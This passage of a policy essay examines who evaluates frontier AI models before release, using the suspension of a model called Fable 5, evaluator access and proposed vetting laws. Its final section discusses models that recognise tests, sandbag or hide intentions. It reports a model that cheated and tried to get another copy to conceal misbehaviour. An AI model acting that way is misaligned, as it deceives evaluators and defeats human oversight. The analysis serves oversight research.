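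Anthropic objected that probably no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to defeat. If one narrow weakness were enough to justify a recall, it argued, developers could hardly release any new models. It also tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones did, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model.

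Over the next 18 days, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work.

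Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious weaknesses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company on 30 June that it no longer needed a license.

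Outsiders can't tell which of these steps mattered most. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way complained in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that the government did not explain its decision to lift the export controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* connected the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. But the new classifier may have been enough, or officials may have concluded the original problem was smaller than they had feared.

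### Power without a published test

The suspension clearly changed a decision, while no one can show that the reviews by METR and AISI did. But the government had never published a test that Fable 5 could pass or fail, so Anthropic could not have prepared for the standard or proved afterwards that it had met it. In Henry and Ottaviani's terms, the government was an evaluator without commitment, free to ask for more at any time.

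Because officials had not published a test in advance, they also could not easily show that they were being fair. Sexton considers GPT-5.5 similar in ability to Fable 5, and asks whether a report of a similar weakness in that model would have led to a similar order. Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War, though there is no proof that this influenced the order.

Anthropic had satisfied one part of the government, but another part overruled that result three days after the launch. Some officials had helped test the safeguards before launch. According to Sexton, those who learned of Amazon's findings had not been involved in the earlier evaluations.

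In the government's defense, an emergency power is most useful when nobody has yet written a test for the danger. If the weakness had exposed the full hacking skill of the underlying model, attackers could have used it during several weeks of evaluation. An order that officials can reverse in 18 days also does less damage than a permanent ban. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to suspend a model at once, with the suspension ending automatically after a short period unless they publish a finding based on a stated standard. Sexton similarly wants time limits on decisions to block a model.

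Anthropic is drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards on four questions: how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the weakness Amazon found would have scored low on the first question because other models could do the same things.

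That would have given the company and the government something definite to argue about. However, the companies writing the standard all sell AI models or services, so they might well make serious weaknesses look minor. The first question also resembles the clauses in company frameworks that depend on what rivals have released, so the standard could loosen as more capable models reached the market. Publishing the standard would at least let critics point this out.

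The table compares the four kinds of judge as they worked in these cases.

| Judge | Access | Time | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything | From training onwards | The developer | With the company's approval | They advise, and executives decide |
| Invited testers | The model and some internal information | A limited period, usually before launch | METR takes no fee; the British government funds AISI | OpenAI had to approve METR's post | None |
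| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | 11 weeks for METR's first review | METR takes no fee but receives free use of the models | No approval needed under the October terms, with limited redactions | None |
| US government | Whatever developers share, plus intelligence | Before release if the developer agrees, and afterwards | Taxpayers | It can keep its reasons to itself | Yes, through export controls |

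None of these judges had all three of employee-level access, independence from the developer, and legal power to stop a release. Embedded evaluators had more information than any other outsiders but no legal power to stop a release. The officials who suspended Fable 5 had that power but, if Sexton is right, had not taken part in the technical work.

### Who would judge under new laws and agreements

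A week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that the order shared responsibility for testing among several security organizations, including the National Security Agency, rather than giving CAISI the central role. The order doesn't require early access, so developers still decide whether to grant it.

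The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In effect, each company's own board and an auditor would judge whether the company was behaving safely. No court can enforce the accord, and a critical audit would not by itself block a release.

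Several state bills would also rely on private auditors. Under Illinois SB 315, outside auditors would examine large developers. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state but leave other laws to determine which systems need an audit. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm from their models. A certifier could therefore influence a release without having the power to forbid it.

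The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton points out a gap in the bill, which doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether it should go ahead.

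Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have the developer withdraw it. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so they still make the first judgment themselves.

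Amodei wants outsiders to judge models first. His November essay proposes "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted by WPXI, along with a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He would also write embedded evaluators into law. Together, these measures would come close to combining access with the power to block models, if evaluators could pass what they learned to the agency that decides. But "and/or" leaves open who would decide. This matters because an agency answers to elected politicians, while a licensed tester may depend on fees from the companies it tests.

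### The case for compulsory vetting

Sexton argues for compulsory vetting mainly because developers can withdraw from a voluntary system. The United States does not let makers of cars, medicines or nuclear reactors decide whether to submit to safety rules, and he sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. He also argues that the government already has some control, because the White House has had something close to a veto since the suspension of Fable 5, and that a law could at least make the use of that veto predictable.

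CAISI would be an obvious agency to do the work, since it already tests models and belongs to the department that handles export controls. But its budget is reportedly $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

A rough calculation suggests that he is right about the shortage. METR used about 27 person-weeks to examine one danger at one company. If CAISI did the same for four dangers in each of four models a year from each of six developers, it would need 96 reviews and about 55 full-time staff. At an assumed $300,000 per person for pay and overheads, that would cost around $16.5 million a year, excluding computing power and laboratory tests. Not every model would need such a deep review, and later reviews might go faster. But CAISI would have almost nothing left for its other work, and it would have to compete for a small group of experts with developers such as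 Anthropic, which raised 5,400 times CAISI's reported annual budget when it sold shares in November.

The first common objection is that reviews would delay releases. Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton acknowledges that agencies such as the FDA can take years to reach a decision. The 30 days in the executive order would be much quicker, but METR needed 11 weeks to study a single question and was still very uncertain. A 30-day review could test a model's skills and safeguards, but it probably could not settle whether the model had learned to hide its behavior. Inspectors who followed a model from training onwards would have more time without delaying release much, but they would need the kind of access only METR now has. If the rules covered every developer selling in the United States, the delay would have less effect on their relative positions, but American companies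 could still become less competitive abroad.

A second worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Under the FRONTIER Act the labs would pay their auditors, and Sexton fears that a poorly designed system could lead auditors to approve models without real scrutiny. The Gujarat experiment suggests some remedies, such as assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and making surprise rechecks. A government agency would not depend on the labs for fees, but its staff may hope to work for a lab later, and they may come to depend on the labs' explanations because the labs know so much more about their models.

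Political misuse is a stronger objection to an agency than to licensed auditors. An administration with the power to approve models could favor its friends or demand changes unrelated to safety. Private auditors would be somewhat more independent of the White House, but they would find it harder to get access to classified information about threats. Under the FRONTIER Act, the final decision would still belong to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. Published tests, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court would limit misuse under either system, but in June the government provided neither a published test nor detailed reasons.

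These objections are good reasons to design a system carefully but weaker reasons to leave things as they are. The suspension of Fable 5 already caused an unplanned interruption and raised suspicions of political motives. Compulsory vetting could make both problems worse if the standards were vague and the agency were slow, as it might well be with a budget of $15 million.

### When a model recognizes the test

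More money and authority would not help evaluators whose tests no longer show how a model behaves elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, could make the model look safer than it is in two ways. The model may follow the rules during the test and break them afterwards, or it could sandbag, which means deliberately failing at dangerous tasks to appear less capable.

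Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, evaluators will see the behavior in 5 percent of all tests. If it recognizes 95 percent, they will see it in only 0.5 percent, and would have about a 61 percent chance of not seeing it in 100 runs. Giving the same test to a second judge would not reveal the problem.

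Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognized a test. Dividing 0.5 percent by the 5 percent of tests it did not recognize gives the true rate of 10 percent. But they would have to estimate the recognition rate, largely from the model's written reasoning, and the estimate would be too low if the model recognized tests without mentioning it there.

METR encountered an early form of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model's written reasoning to look a certain way, since that might have taught it to conceal its intentions, and the company's monitoring had caught misconduct during internal use. METR thought this made OpenAI more likely to notice worse behavior too.

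In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. If a later model misbehaves much less in tests, it may have become more reliable or just better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Embedded evaluators and the developer's own staff can compare a model's test results with records of what it did during months of real work, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Invited testers usually can't make this comparison, and a government agency could do so only if the law gave it those records. The comparison would still fail for a model that assumed somebody was always watching, because it would behave well both in tests and in real work, and nobody would know what it would do once it believed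 the monitoring had stopped.
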